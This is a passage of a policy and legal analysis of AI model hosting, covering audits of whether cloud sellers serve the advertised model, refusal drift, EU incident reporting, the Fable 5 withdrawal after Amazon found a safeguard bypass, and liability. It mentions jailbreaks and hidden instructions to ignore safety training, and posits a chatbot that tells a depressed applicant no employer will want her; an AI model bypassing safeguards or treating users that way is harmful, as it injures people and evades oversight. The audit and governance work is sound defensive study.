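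*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applies this method to longer answers by counting the positions at which two answers contain the same token. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test typically detected a compressed or watermarked model 77% of the time.

### What audits of sellers have found

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied their test to 31 endpoints that nine companies ran for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test and Amazon's failed several, while Azure's and Together AI's passed them all. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Auditing an endpoint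 cost about a dollar at most. The endpoints may have changed since, and a failed test doesn't show whether a seller compressed the model, changed a setting or made a mistake.

Cai and colleagues showed that benchmark scores, though a simpler check, don't reveal whether a model has been compressed. On a broad test of knowledge, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits. On school mathematics, the gap was less than a point and smaller than the variation between runs. Benchmark questions are also published, so a dishonest seller could recognise them and send only those to the real model. Volkswagen used the same trick to get its diesel cars through emissions tests.

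Gao's test did no better than chance when Cai and colleagues simulated a seller that sent only a fifth of its requests to a compressed copy of the model. The test's repeated prompts are also easy for a seller to spot.

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send the seller each prompt only once. They draw the prompts from real conversations so that the audit looks like normal traffic. A trusted copy of the model answers each prompt 100 times. Software scores every answer, including the seller's, by how far down its tokens appear in the trusted copy's list of likely next tokens, then ranks the seller's answer among the other 100. If the seller runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so over 100 prompts about ten of its answers should land in the top tenth. If 25 do, the seller is almost certainly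 running something else.

In simulations, this method caught hidden instructions to ignore safety training far more reliably than it caught compression. It mostly missed 8-bit copies, but that is tolerable if they behave like the original, and the hidden instructions are much more dangerous.

The team also tested sellers' live endpoints. Llama-3.2-3B on Nebius and Novita differed from the team's own copy, but a Gemma model on Nebius did not. Gao's test flagged a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face in every trial, while the new test rarely did. Gao's test had detected a trivial difference. The endpoint left out the space at the start of each answer, and the test stopped flagging the model once the researchers put the space back.

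Gateways, which pass requests on to other companies' servers, create a further problem because they can send some of the traffic to a cheaper model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes IRIS, a method that prompts an endpoint for random numbers or strings. Each model's answers deviate from true randomness in a different way, so a classifier can learn to tell the models apart.

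Suppose a gateway sends 10% of requests to a substitute model, and half of the substitute's strings are ones the real model would almost never produce. Each query then has a 5% chance of exposing the gateway, and the chance that 60 queries all fail to expose it is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. If the gateway diverts only 5% of requests, the auditor needs about 120 queries for the same chance of detection. As the diverted share falls, the number of queries needed rises much faster if the two models produce similar strings, because an odd string might then have come from the real one.

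Tests of IRIS used simulated gateways built from the real answers of 17 models. When a gateway sent 30% of requests to a substitute model, 80 queries detected the substitution 85% of the time, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases without substitution. The 85% figure excludes 54 of the 272 pairs of models, mostly closely related ones, that the method couldn't tell apart well enough.

IRIS also distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of companies selling the same open-weight model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute the differences to compression and low-level software. If almost every pair of sellers differs, a test that only detects whether they differ is of little use to a safety regulator, who needs to know how large the difference is and whether it affects refusals.

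### Safety behaviour across sellers

Hardly any published research answers that question for authorised sellers. The audits of live hosts described above compared ordinary text, code or random strings, not refusals.

The closest evidence concerns unofficial resellers, which offer models such as GPT-5 cheaply or in countries where the developer doesn't sell them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 such services that researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and audited three in detail. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a test of whether they served the advertised model. One service's "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

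The team sent harmful requests in several disguises, including text with its letters reversed, and had another model score how harmful each answer was from 0 to 1. On one set of requests with the letters reversed, Google's own endpoint for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90, while the three resellers scored about 0.67. For GPT-5 mini with another disguise, one reseller scored 0.04 and OpenAI scored 0.02, a difference too small to mean much.

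The resellers' versions of Gemini may have scored lower because they were worse at following disguised requests, rather than because they were safer. They also got only about 37% on a medical exam, compared with 84% on Google's endpoint. The study covers companies that hide where their answers come from, and it would be unfair to assume the same of Amazon or Microsoft.

Comparisons between developers don't show whether a model behaves the same on every cloud either. *RefusalBench* (2026) finds that Anthropic's service refused biological research questions far more often than any other developer's. Almost all of its strict refusals carried the same "safety_policy" code, so the paper attributes them to how users reach the model, not to the weights. A refusal rate measured on Anthropic's own service may therefore not hold on another cloud, even if the weights are identical.

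Kaya's design would work well for comparing sellers. An auditor could send the same 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts to D, A and C, and count how many responses change from refusal to answer and how many change from answer to refusal. Repeating the run on D's own endpoint would show how much changes by chance. The results would usefully include the effect of any filter a cloud had added, since customers get the filter and the model together. The auditor would need the sellers' permission, because an account that sends 400 harmful requests looks like an attacker's.

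### Faults that developers found

Sellers can serve different versions of a model without anyone intending it. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described faults that had made Claude's answers worse for several weeks, more often for customers who bought it directly from Anthropic than for those who bought it through a cloud. One fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. At its peak it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in one hour, but never more than 0.18% on Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google's cloud. The other two faults, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, affected only Anthropic's own service.

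By 16 September, Anthropic had fixed the routing fault on its own service and Google's cloud, but the fix was still rolling out on Bedrock. Anthropic's evaluations had failed to detect the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the company's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. These faults affected quality, and Anthropic reported no effect on refusals, but evaluations that fail to detect Thai characters in English answers might also fail to detect a small drop in refusals.

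Moonshot AI publishes a comparison of the companies that sell its Kimi models, called the *K2 Vendor Verifier*. For the November 2025 results, it sent each seller 4,000 requests and examined the tool calls, which are structured commands a model uses to get other software to do something, such as search a calendar. It measured how closely each seller's service matched Moonshot's own in when it called a tool, and how many calls had the correct format.

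Moonshot ran the test several times on its own service. Agreement between runs never fell below 75.8%, so it set the pass mark for Kimi K2 Thinking at 73%. Two of the eleven outside sellers failed. One of them, Chutes, made 3,657 tool calls, compared with 1,958 on Moonshot's service. Among sellers that passed, the share of correctly formatted calls ranged from 85% at Together AI to 100% at Fireworks. Moonshot designed the test and competes with these companies, but anyone can check its results because it published the code and half of the test questions.

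Some of the gap comes from the inference software. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, produced correctly formatted tool calls only 87% of the time in the same test. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes getting "shockingly different results" when running an earlier Kimi model on vLLM instead of using Moonshot's service. Moonshot's service had made 1,286 tool calls without a formatting error. An honest host can therefore sell a worse model even when it uses the right weights and popular software.

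Moonshot released a broader set of checks with Kimi K2.6 in 2026. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six, which cover settings, reading text in images, visual reasoning, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before customers do. None of the six checks measures refusals, though adding a few hundred harmful prompts would take very little computing time compared with the rest.

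### What each remedy needs from the seller

| Remedy | What the seller must provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers from outside | Ordinary access | Needs a trusted copy or endpoint and often misses light compression |
| A developer's test suite | Ordinary access, and ideally cooperation before launch | A seller can recognise published questions |
| Comparing token probabilities | The probability the model gave each token | Sellers can withhold them, and they vary with hardware |
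| Signed inference on secure hardware | Special chips, a signed report and software that outsiders can inspect | Shows what ran, not whether it is safe |

Small changes to a model are much easier to detect from its token probabilities than from the text it generates. But Cai and colleagues reported that neither Bedrock nor Anthropic's own service returned these probabilities in March 2025.

A signature from host C proves only that host C sent an answer. Proving which model produced the answer requires a signature from hardware that host C can't tamper with. Some recent Nvidia chips can run a model in a sealed area that the server's owner can't alter. The hardware computes a short fingerprint of the software and weights loaded there, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The customer then compares this fingerprint with that of the approved version. D could publish fingerprints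 for a closed model without revealing its weights.

Cai and colleagues tested the secure mode on a small Llama model. With 64 requests running at once, it reduced total output by less than 3% and increased the wait for the first token by 16%. That slowdown seems acceptable, at least for a model that fits on one chip. A purely cryptographic proof wouldn't need special chips but is far too slow. Gao and colleagues cite a method that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model.

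Getting clouds to agree is harder. AWS, for example, may not want outsiders to inspect its inference engine. Customers also have to trust the chip maker, and the fingerprint has to cover the classifiers and standing instructions as well as the weights. Even then, a host could truthfully prove that it runs a 4-bit copy that refuses half as often as the original. Secure hardware is the best defence against a seller that lies, but customers still need behavioural tests to find out whether the approved version is safe.

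### Whose duty the check is

The AI Act doesn't expressly require anyone to compare the copies that different sellers run. The closest requirement is D's duty to assess systemic risk, which D could hardly fulfil without knowing whether A's copy still refuses the same requests as its own. D can write such a test into its contract with A, or buy access to A's endpoint and run the test as an ordinary customer. It can also test host C as a customer, but it usually can't make C fix anything. Moonshot's checks are voluntary, and the main penalty for doing badly is a poor place on a public list.

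For a high-risk system, H has to do the checking, because it will have to vouch for its tool's accuracy even though the results depend on the copy of the model that A runs. Testing once isn't enough, because A can change the software the next day. If the model is closed, H can't get a trusted copy to test against. It could compare A's outputs with those from D's own endpoint, but the developer's endpoint can be the faulty one, as it was in August 2025.

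H can instead use A's earlier answers from the same endpoint as the trusted sample, an option Gao and colleagues point out. H could save ten answers to each of 25 prompts on the day it finishes its conformity assessment, collect a fresh set every month, and repeat its bias and accuracy tests whenever the two sets differ. This would cost a few euros a month and require nobody's permission. The comparison would show only that something had changed, so H should also use its written agreement with A to ask for notice of any new compression or inference software.

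This arrangement leaves out everyone who uses the model for something that isn't high-risk. A teenager who talks to a chatbot on host C depends on refusals that D trained and C may have weakened, and nobody has to check them. The simplest remedy would be to require each company that runs a model to compare its refusals with the developer's reference results before launch and after every significant change, and to publish the difference. The developer would have to supply the prompts and specify how much difference is acceptable, as Moonshot already does for tool calls. A large cloud provider could do this in an afternoon, and a small host could use the developer's scripts.

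## Reporting faults and withdrawing a model from every channel

Suppose H's monthly comparison shows that cloud A's endpoint has changed. In the same week, a supermarket chain complains that no applicant with maternity leave on her CV has reached its shortlists since the spring. H has to tell the right people and get the fault fixed for every employer that uses the tool. The AI Act has one set of rules for high-risk systems like H's and another for models with systemic risk like D's, but neither requires A to do anything.

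### Deadlines for serious incidents

The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 55 requires D to keep track of such incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets fixed deadlines for these reports. H's deadlines are in the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, and H reports to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened.

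| Harm | D, under the Code | H, under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days | 15 days |
| Breach of EU law that harms people across several countries | No separate deadline | 2 days |

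D's time to report starts when D learns that its model was involved. H's starts when H learns of the incident or, in some cases, when the employer does, so an employer that is slow to pass on a complaint can use up H's time. Neither deadline depends on what A knows, even if A's reviewers have read the whole attack in the traffic logs.

D's first report can be short, covering the dates, the harm, the known chain of events and D's response. D then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The later reports should explain the root cause, including the inputs that produced the harmful output. For an incident on A's servers, D would have to get those inputs from A or from the customer.

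The Commission published a form for these model reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. It had issued separate draft guidance on high-risk systems that September (European Commission, 2025). Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as the law firm act legal explains in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, so companies have one less reason to keep quiet.

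Both companies also have to look for problems. Article 72 requires H to collect and analyse data on its tool's performance for as long as the tool is in use. The Code suggests that D collect user feedback, pay people who find flaws, and search forums and known malware for signs of misuse. It expressly requires D to monitor the model inside D's own products, but not the copy that A runs.

### H's position before December 2027

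The reporting duty for high-risk systems has been in force since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement*. The July amendments postponed only parts of the EU AI Act's Chapter III, and Articles 72 and 73 are in a later chapter. But the rule that makes a hiring tool high-risk is in Chapter III, and under the Act's *Article 113* it doesn't apply to tools like H's until 2 December 2027.

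H therefore has a duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems, but arguably none of its systems counts as high-risk yet. H can fairly argue that it can wait, though reporting a clear case of discrimination early would have little downside for H. The employer's duty to tell H about incidents also starts in December 2027, as do the duties to correct or withdraw a faulty system.

### From an employer's complaint to D

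Once all these rules apply, the supermarket chain must report a serious incident first to H, then to any distributor and the national authority. But a recruiter may not notice the incident, because they see one shortlist at a time and the pattern appears only when someone compares forty.

H runs the same CVs with and without the maternity leave and confirms the fault. If women have lost interviews because of it, this is probably a breach of EU equality law and therefore a serious incident. H has 15 days to report it, or two if the tool has harmed applicants across several countries. Until H has informed the authority, it must not investigate in a way that changes the tool and could affect a later evaluation of the cause. A has no such restriction and might update its inference software overnight without knowing about the fault. For many models, A also keeps no record of the traffic.

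Suppose the fault began when A switched to a new 4-bit copy of the model. H opens a support ticket, and A fixes the fault by going back to the old copy. D never hears about it, although another cloud may compress the model in the same way.

If the cause is D's training, A finds nothing wrong with its own servers and may close the ticket. The Act doesn't require A to forward the report. If A does forward it, A probably can't include the CVs, because they contain personal data. D then receives a description without examples and may not be able to reproduce the fault on its own endpoint, so the report can get lost even if everyone acts in good faith.

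H has two ways to reach D without going through A. Signatories to the Code must tell downstream companies and users about any direct channel for reporting serious incidents, so H can write to D directly. The national authority must also notify the Commission immediately of every serious incident reported to it, and the AI Office can then question D. This official route is slower but more dependable, because it doesn't rely on A's support desk, but it covers only serious incidents. If the tool merely ranks good nurses too low, H has to rely on its contracts and on D's willingness to consider its report.

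### Correcting, withdrawing and recalling

Under Article 20, H must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall its tool if it has reason to think that the tool doesn't comply with the Act. It must also inform its distributors and, where relevant, the employers. Withdrawal stops further sales and a recall takes the product back from customers or puts it out of use, but H can do both by switching off one server.

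Article 24 gives distributors a smaller version of this duty. If a recruitment agency sells H's tool under H's name and learns that the tool discriminates, the agency must stop selling it. The agency must also correct, withdraw or recall the units it has already supplied, or make sure that H does. If the tool poses a risk, the agency must warn H and the authorities immediately.

Neither article applies to a model on its own. If D's model proved dangerous, the Act wouldn't require A to stop selling it or to tell D what A had found. Under the Code, D may continue to supply a model only while its systemic risks are acceptable, and must otherwise restrict, withdraw or recall it as necessary. D can do this on A's servers only through its contract with A or with A's cooperation.

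Different authorities can order these steps. A national authority supervises H's tool, and the Commission supervises D's model. According to the recitals of the European Union's July amendments, the AI Office also supervises most systems that a developer builds on its own model, such as D's chatbot, and can have them withdrawn or recalled. A plain endpoint on A's servers has no separate supervisor under these rules.

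### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 from every seller in one evening. It had released the model on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, the restricted version with fewer safeguards. Amazon sold Fable from the first day, under terms that sent customers' traffic to Anthropic.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first (Hellard, *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*). On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with senior US officials, according to media reports collected by Nolan (2026) in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. It is unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback, but Amazon would say only that governments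 often ask it about potential security risks.

Officials and Anthropic's Dario Amodei then had several calls. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order from the Commerce Department that barred it from giving any foreign national access to either model. The ban covered people abroad, non-citizens living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

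InfoQ reported that Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access to Fable for all users, and AWS did so that day. The software company Vercel also suspended Fable on its AI Gateway, which passes requests on to many models. Vercel told customers it didn't know whether access would return, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order*.

### Two accounts of the flaw

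Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding a narrow bypass that had revealed a few minor, previously known software vulnerabilities. Testers inside and outside government had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a flaw this small and said that such a standard would stop almost every new release.

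David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave a very different account of the dispute. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the government had acted reluctantly after Amodei refused. Senior officials told Politico they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had been given 90 minutes to pull the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat.

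Both accounts of the talks could be largely true. Officials may have spent hours discussing a jailbreak without calling it a national security threat, and Amodei may have thought he was having a technical disagreement while they thought he was refusing. No public record of the calls shows whether this is what happened.

The evidence about the flaw itself is better. Anthropic spent two weeks working with Amazon and the government, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every other model in Anthropic's test could do the same, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could do it too, so an order against Anthropic couldn't keep this ability from foreigners.

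Anthropic chose and ran those tests, and it wanted its product back on sale. The tests also cover only what was in Amazon's report. Officials may have feared that people who had found a small gap within days would soon find a larger one. Anthropic itself said the hacking abilities behind the safeguards exceeded those of all but the most skilled human experts. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, wrote that if the company described its product as a munition in every press release, "eventually a government takes you at ..." (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

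Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China of having used the bypass, but didn't learn what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion with the company. Some critics saw the order as punishment for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, ongoing since the winter, over military uses of its models. Sacks denied that the order and the dispute were connected.

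Based on what has been published, Anthropic has the better case about how serious the finding was. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the same Commerce Department that issued the order, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The researchers would be unlikely to reach that conclusion if the safeguards were weak enough to justify an emergency order.

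### The terms of Fable's return

On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July. Customers on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry had to wait longer, and Anthropic promised only to restore their access as quickly as possible.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests during ordinary coding. Tom's Hardware described the classifier as the fix that ended the standoff. AWS has to run the new classifier on Bedrock.

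Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials early access to important new models and their safeguards.
- It will tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic presented these partly as a continuation of existing work and partly as its own proposals. It didn't say whether the government had made any of them a condition of lifting the order.

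Anthropic started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Its four criteria are how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. Such a scale would have helped in June, when the two sides had no agreed way to compare flaws. But the companies drafting it also sell the models, and a government may reasonably want to judge for itself when a score is high enough to act.

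### A reseller as safety tester

Amazon did safety work that the AI Act doesn't require of a reseller. Even if it had found the flaw in the EU, it could lawfully have told no one. The flaw wouldn't have counted as a serious incident, since no public evidence shows that it harmed anyone. The Code uses "near miss" for a case where harm could have happened, and signatories have to report near misses only where they seem connected to a serious incident.

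A large cloud is well placed to do these tests because it has security staff and can try the exact version that its customers use. Amazon also has mixed motives, since it earns money from Claude and trains competing models. Nothing in the public record shows that competition influenced Jassy, and Hellard reports that Jassy spoke about advanced models in general, not only Anthropic's. But a developer might hesitate to share its model's weaknesses with a reseller that could take them to the government within days.

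Clearer disclosure rules would help both sides. In ordinary software security, a researcher usually gives the manufacturer some time to fix a flaw before publishing it. The Code has a similar arrangement for independent outside evaluators. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its conditions, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. But a cloud that earns money from the developer's model might not qualify, because the Code defines independence as having no financial or operational dependence on the developer. D and A could write similar rules into their contract, with a much shorter period for dangerous flaws and an agreed point at which A may go to the authorities.

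### Why the withdrawal worked

Anthropic could cut off every channel because all of them depended on it. It operated the Foundry service itself. It had no access to the copy on Bedrock, but AWS is an American company that wants to sell the next Claude model, so it had little reason to refuse to withdraw this one. Vercel never held the weights and could only pass requests to a company that did. A seller with its own copy, no interest in future models and no presence in the United States might have refused.

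Export law also reached further down the supply chain than the AI Act does. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the case as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. It warned that the duties might extend to companies that had built Fable into their own tools. An American company could breach the controls if a foreign employee used an office program that sent questions to Fable in the background. The firm advised companies to check their software for indirect connections, including tools that automatically switch to the newest model.

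The order was poorly matched to the flaw as a safety measure. As written, it would have let an American criminal keep using the bypass while barring a French hospital from harmless uses. Everyone lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users the order covered. The government's letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic says it supports a power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

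Europeans had no say in the withdrawal of Fable. The European Commission had no enforcement powers over models until August, so it could not have ordered or reversed the withdrawal. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable when it became unavailable. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, called AI infrastructure as essential as electricity and warned that others can unplug what they control.

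If H had moved its tool to Fable that week, it would have had to switch models overnight, and its tests and documentation would have covered a model it could no longer use. A downstream company therefore needs a substitute model that it has tested for accuracy and bias before an emergency, because a fallback that keeps the tool running might still rank people differently.

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

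The Commission's inquiry into the summer's break-ins shows how much more slowly product law works. Both companies told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, officials said in a report carried by Euronext. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

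Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the AI Office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Uuk writes that in November the Commission added questions about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The possible formal investigations into the summer break-ins would begin more than four months after the companies disclosed them, whereas Fable was off the market a day after Jassy spoke to officials. Yet the break-ins were actual intrusions into other organisations, while the bypass had, as far as anyone has shown, exposed only minor vulnerabilities. The first response looks too slow and the second too fast, because a regulator facing an active danger can't spend months collecting replies, but a developer should have a chance to answer the evidence.

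The Commission may be able to use the Code to answer the argument that the Act doesn't cover research. Signatories promise to track and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and their five-day deadline expressly includes cyberattacks. The Code can't extend the Act's scope, but OpenAI and Anthropic, as signatories, accepted reporting duties that begin before a model goes on sale. Both companies came forward before the public found out, but the Commission could still ask when each first knew that its model was involved.

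A recall makes sense only for a model that is on the EU market, but Cornelißen reports that the Commission declined to say which versions were available there. Three campaign groups and researchers including Stuart Russell have asked EU leaders to support the full range of measures, up to removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check developers' claims itself, because many of the duties depend on what companies report about their own models.

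### Weights that nobody can call back

None of this would have worked for the model on host C. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, anyone could have downloaded them before the order arrived on the 12th. Anthropic could have closed its own endpoint and the government could have pressured American hosts, but copies in Singapore or on a student's hard disk would have kept running, with or without the new classifier.

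D can still respond to a fault in an open model by publishing a corrected version, warning the hosts it knows, and using its licence against large companies that ignore the warning. These steps help when the host is honest and the fault is accidental. Most hosts would want to replace a model that gives wrong medical doses, but someone who downloaded a model because it helps with cyberattacks will keep the faulty version.

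EU law reflects this difference in at least one place, the ban on systems without reasonable safeguards against sexual abuse material, which took effect on 2 December 2026. When people get around those safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the way it released the system, and the recitals give open-source releases as an example. This is fair to developers because it doesn't require the impossible, but it gives victims of open systems less protection.

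D therefore has to make its corrections for the most dangerous abilities before publication. The Code suggests releasing a model in stages, first through a controlled endpoint and only later, if at all, as a download. Amazon found a flaw in Fable within three days of its release on a controlled endpoint, and Anthropic could still fix it for every customer.

The same control lets a government switch off a hospital's software in another country. A European company that runs open weights on its own machines doesn't face that risk, and after June 2026 it has good reason to value its independence from a distant supplier. That independence may well matter more than the ability to recall the model if the model screens CVs, but recall matters more if it can break into networks better than almost any human.

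## Who pays when the model causes harm

Fines under the AI Act go to public budgets, and withdrawing a faulty tool only prevents future harm. People the model has already harmed must seek compensation under liability law, which determines who owes it. The Act gives them no claim for damages, so a company can break it without owing them anything, and a company that complies can still have to pay under liability law.

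### Software as a product

For many victims in the EU, the best way to get compensation will be through the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in a cloud, and counts the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Manufacturers must pay for the damage their defective products cause, even if they took every precaution.

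A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect or as the law requires. If H breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court presumes that H's product is defective unless H proves otherwise. But complying with the law is a full defence only if compliance is what made the product defective.

This presumption extends a gap in the AI Act to liability. Cloud A has no duties under Articles 53 to 55, so a victim can't show that it breached them. D has duties, but they mostly concern large-scale risks, and a court may doubt that lawmakers wrote them to protect a single job applicant.

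The Directive applies to products first supplied in the EU after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left products first supplied on that day under neither the old directive nor the new one. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the date.

Each member state has to pass its own law before a victim can rely on the new rules against a company, and many will miss the 9 December deadline. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve countries had drafts and seven had taken only first steps. The law firm knew of no progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), but on 4 December Austria still had only a ministry's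 draft. At least four countries are therefore ready, and others may have finished since August. In late countries, victims have to argue from the older national law, which the courts should interpret in line with the Directive as far as that law's wording allows.

### An injury and a lost job

Suppose H launches a new chatbot in spring 2027 to interview applicants, using D's closed model on cloud A. One applicant, Nora, explains that depression caused the two-year gap in her CV. The chatbot spends the rest of the interview telling her that no employer will ever want her. Her depression returns, she spends three weeks in hospital, and she can't do her current job for six months.

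The Directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Injury expressly includes medically recognised harm to mental health, so Nora can claim if a doctor certifies hers. She doesn't have to be H's customer. She can recover her treatment costs and lost income, plus compensation for suffering where national law allows it. If she earns €3,000 a month, her lost income is €18,000.

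Another applicant loses the same €18,000 because H's tool ranked her low for having taken maternity leave, and she gets nothing under the Directive. Under its recitals, pure economic loss and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves. A claimant can recover lost money only when the loss results from one of the kinds of damage the Directive lists. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses them money.

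The rejected applicant may still have a claim under equality law, most obviously against the employer. In the United States she might also have one against H. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California allowed a claim that the vendor of an AI screening tool had acted as the employer's agent.

Employers can't recover their own losses under the Directive. It compensates only natural persons, and it excludes property used exclusively for work and any data used professionally.

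### H is liable for every component

H is the easiest company to sue because it is the chatbot's manufacturer and is also liable for any defective component built into the chatbot under H's control. Nora therefore doesn't need to know whether the fault lay in D's weights, A's servers or H's own instructions.

H might reply that the chatbot was safe at launch and became dangerous in June, when A switched to a 4-bit copy of the model. A toy maker can escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the toy left the factory. H can't use this defence if the defect comes from software within "the manufacturer's control", which covers updates that H supplies or allows someone else to supply. The chatbot as a whole also stays within H's control as long as H can update it.

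H accepted terms that let A change its service, so H seems to have consented to this change even if A never announced it. Under the recitals, however, a manufacturer doesn't consent to a component merely by leaving a connection technically possible or failing to forbid it. This rule would protect the maker of a smart speaker whose owner connects an unknown brand of lamp, but it hardly fits a company that builds its whole product on A's endpoint.

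H could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. That defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not on what H knew, and researchers had already published experiments in which compressed models stopped refusing requests they had previously refused. In Finland, H couldn't raise this defence at all, according to Reed Smith.

A defendant could argue that the chatbot only gave Nora words. The Directive doesn't treat information as a product, so the publisher of a cruel e-book isn't liable under it. But Nora's complaint is about how the software responded to her, not about the content of a fixed file. Under the recitals, a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Nora seems to have the better argument, though the courts still have to settle the distinction between information and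 software.

### What cloud A could be liable for

A has no role under the AI Act for a model on its own, but it could have several under the Directive.

The most likely way for A to be liable is as the supplier of a "related service", a digital service without which a product can't perform one of its functions. A related service counts as a component, and the recitals give the example of live traffic data in a navigation system. H's chatbot can't answer anyone without A's inference, so A's service fits the definition well. If that service was defective, Nora can sue A as well as H. A might compare itself to an internet provider, whose service doesn't count as a related service, but A runs the software that produces the chatbot's words, while an internet provider only carries them.

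A could also be liable as the manufacturer of a modified model if it compressed D's model without D's consent. Where safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee.
- It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new one or increases the risk.

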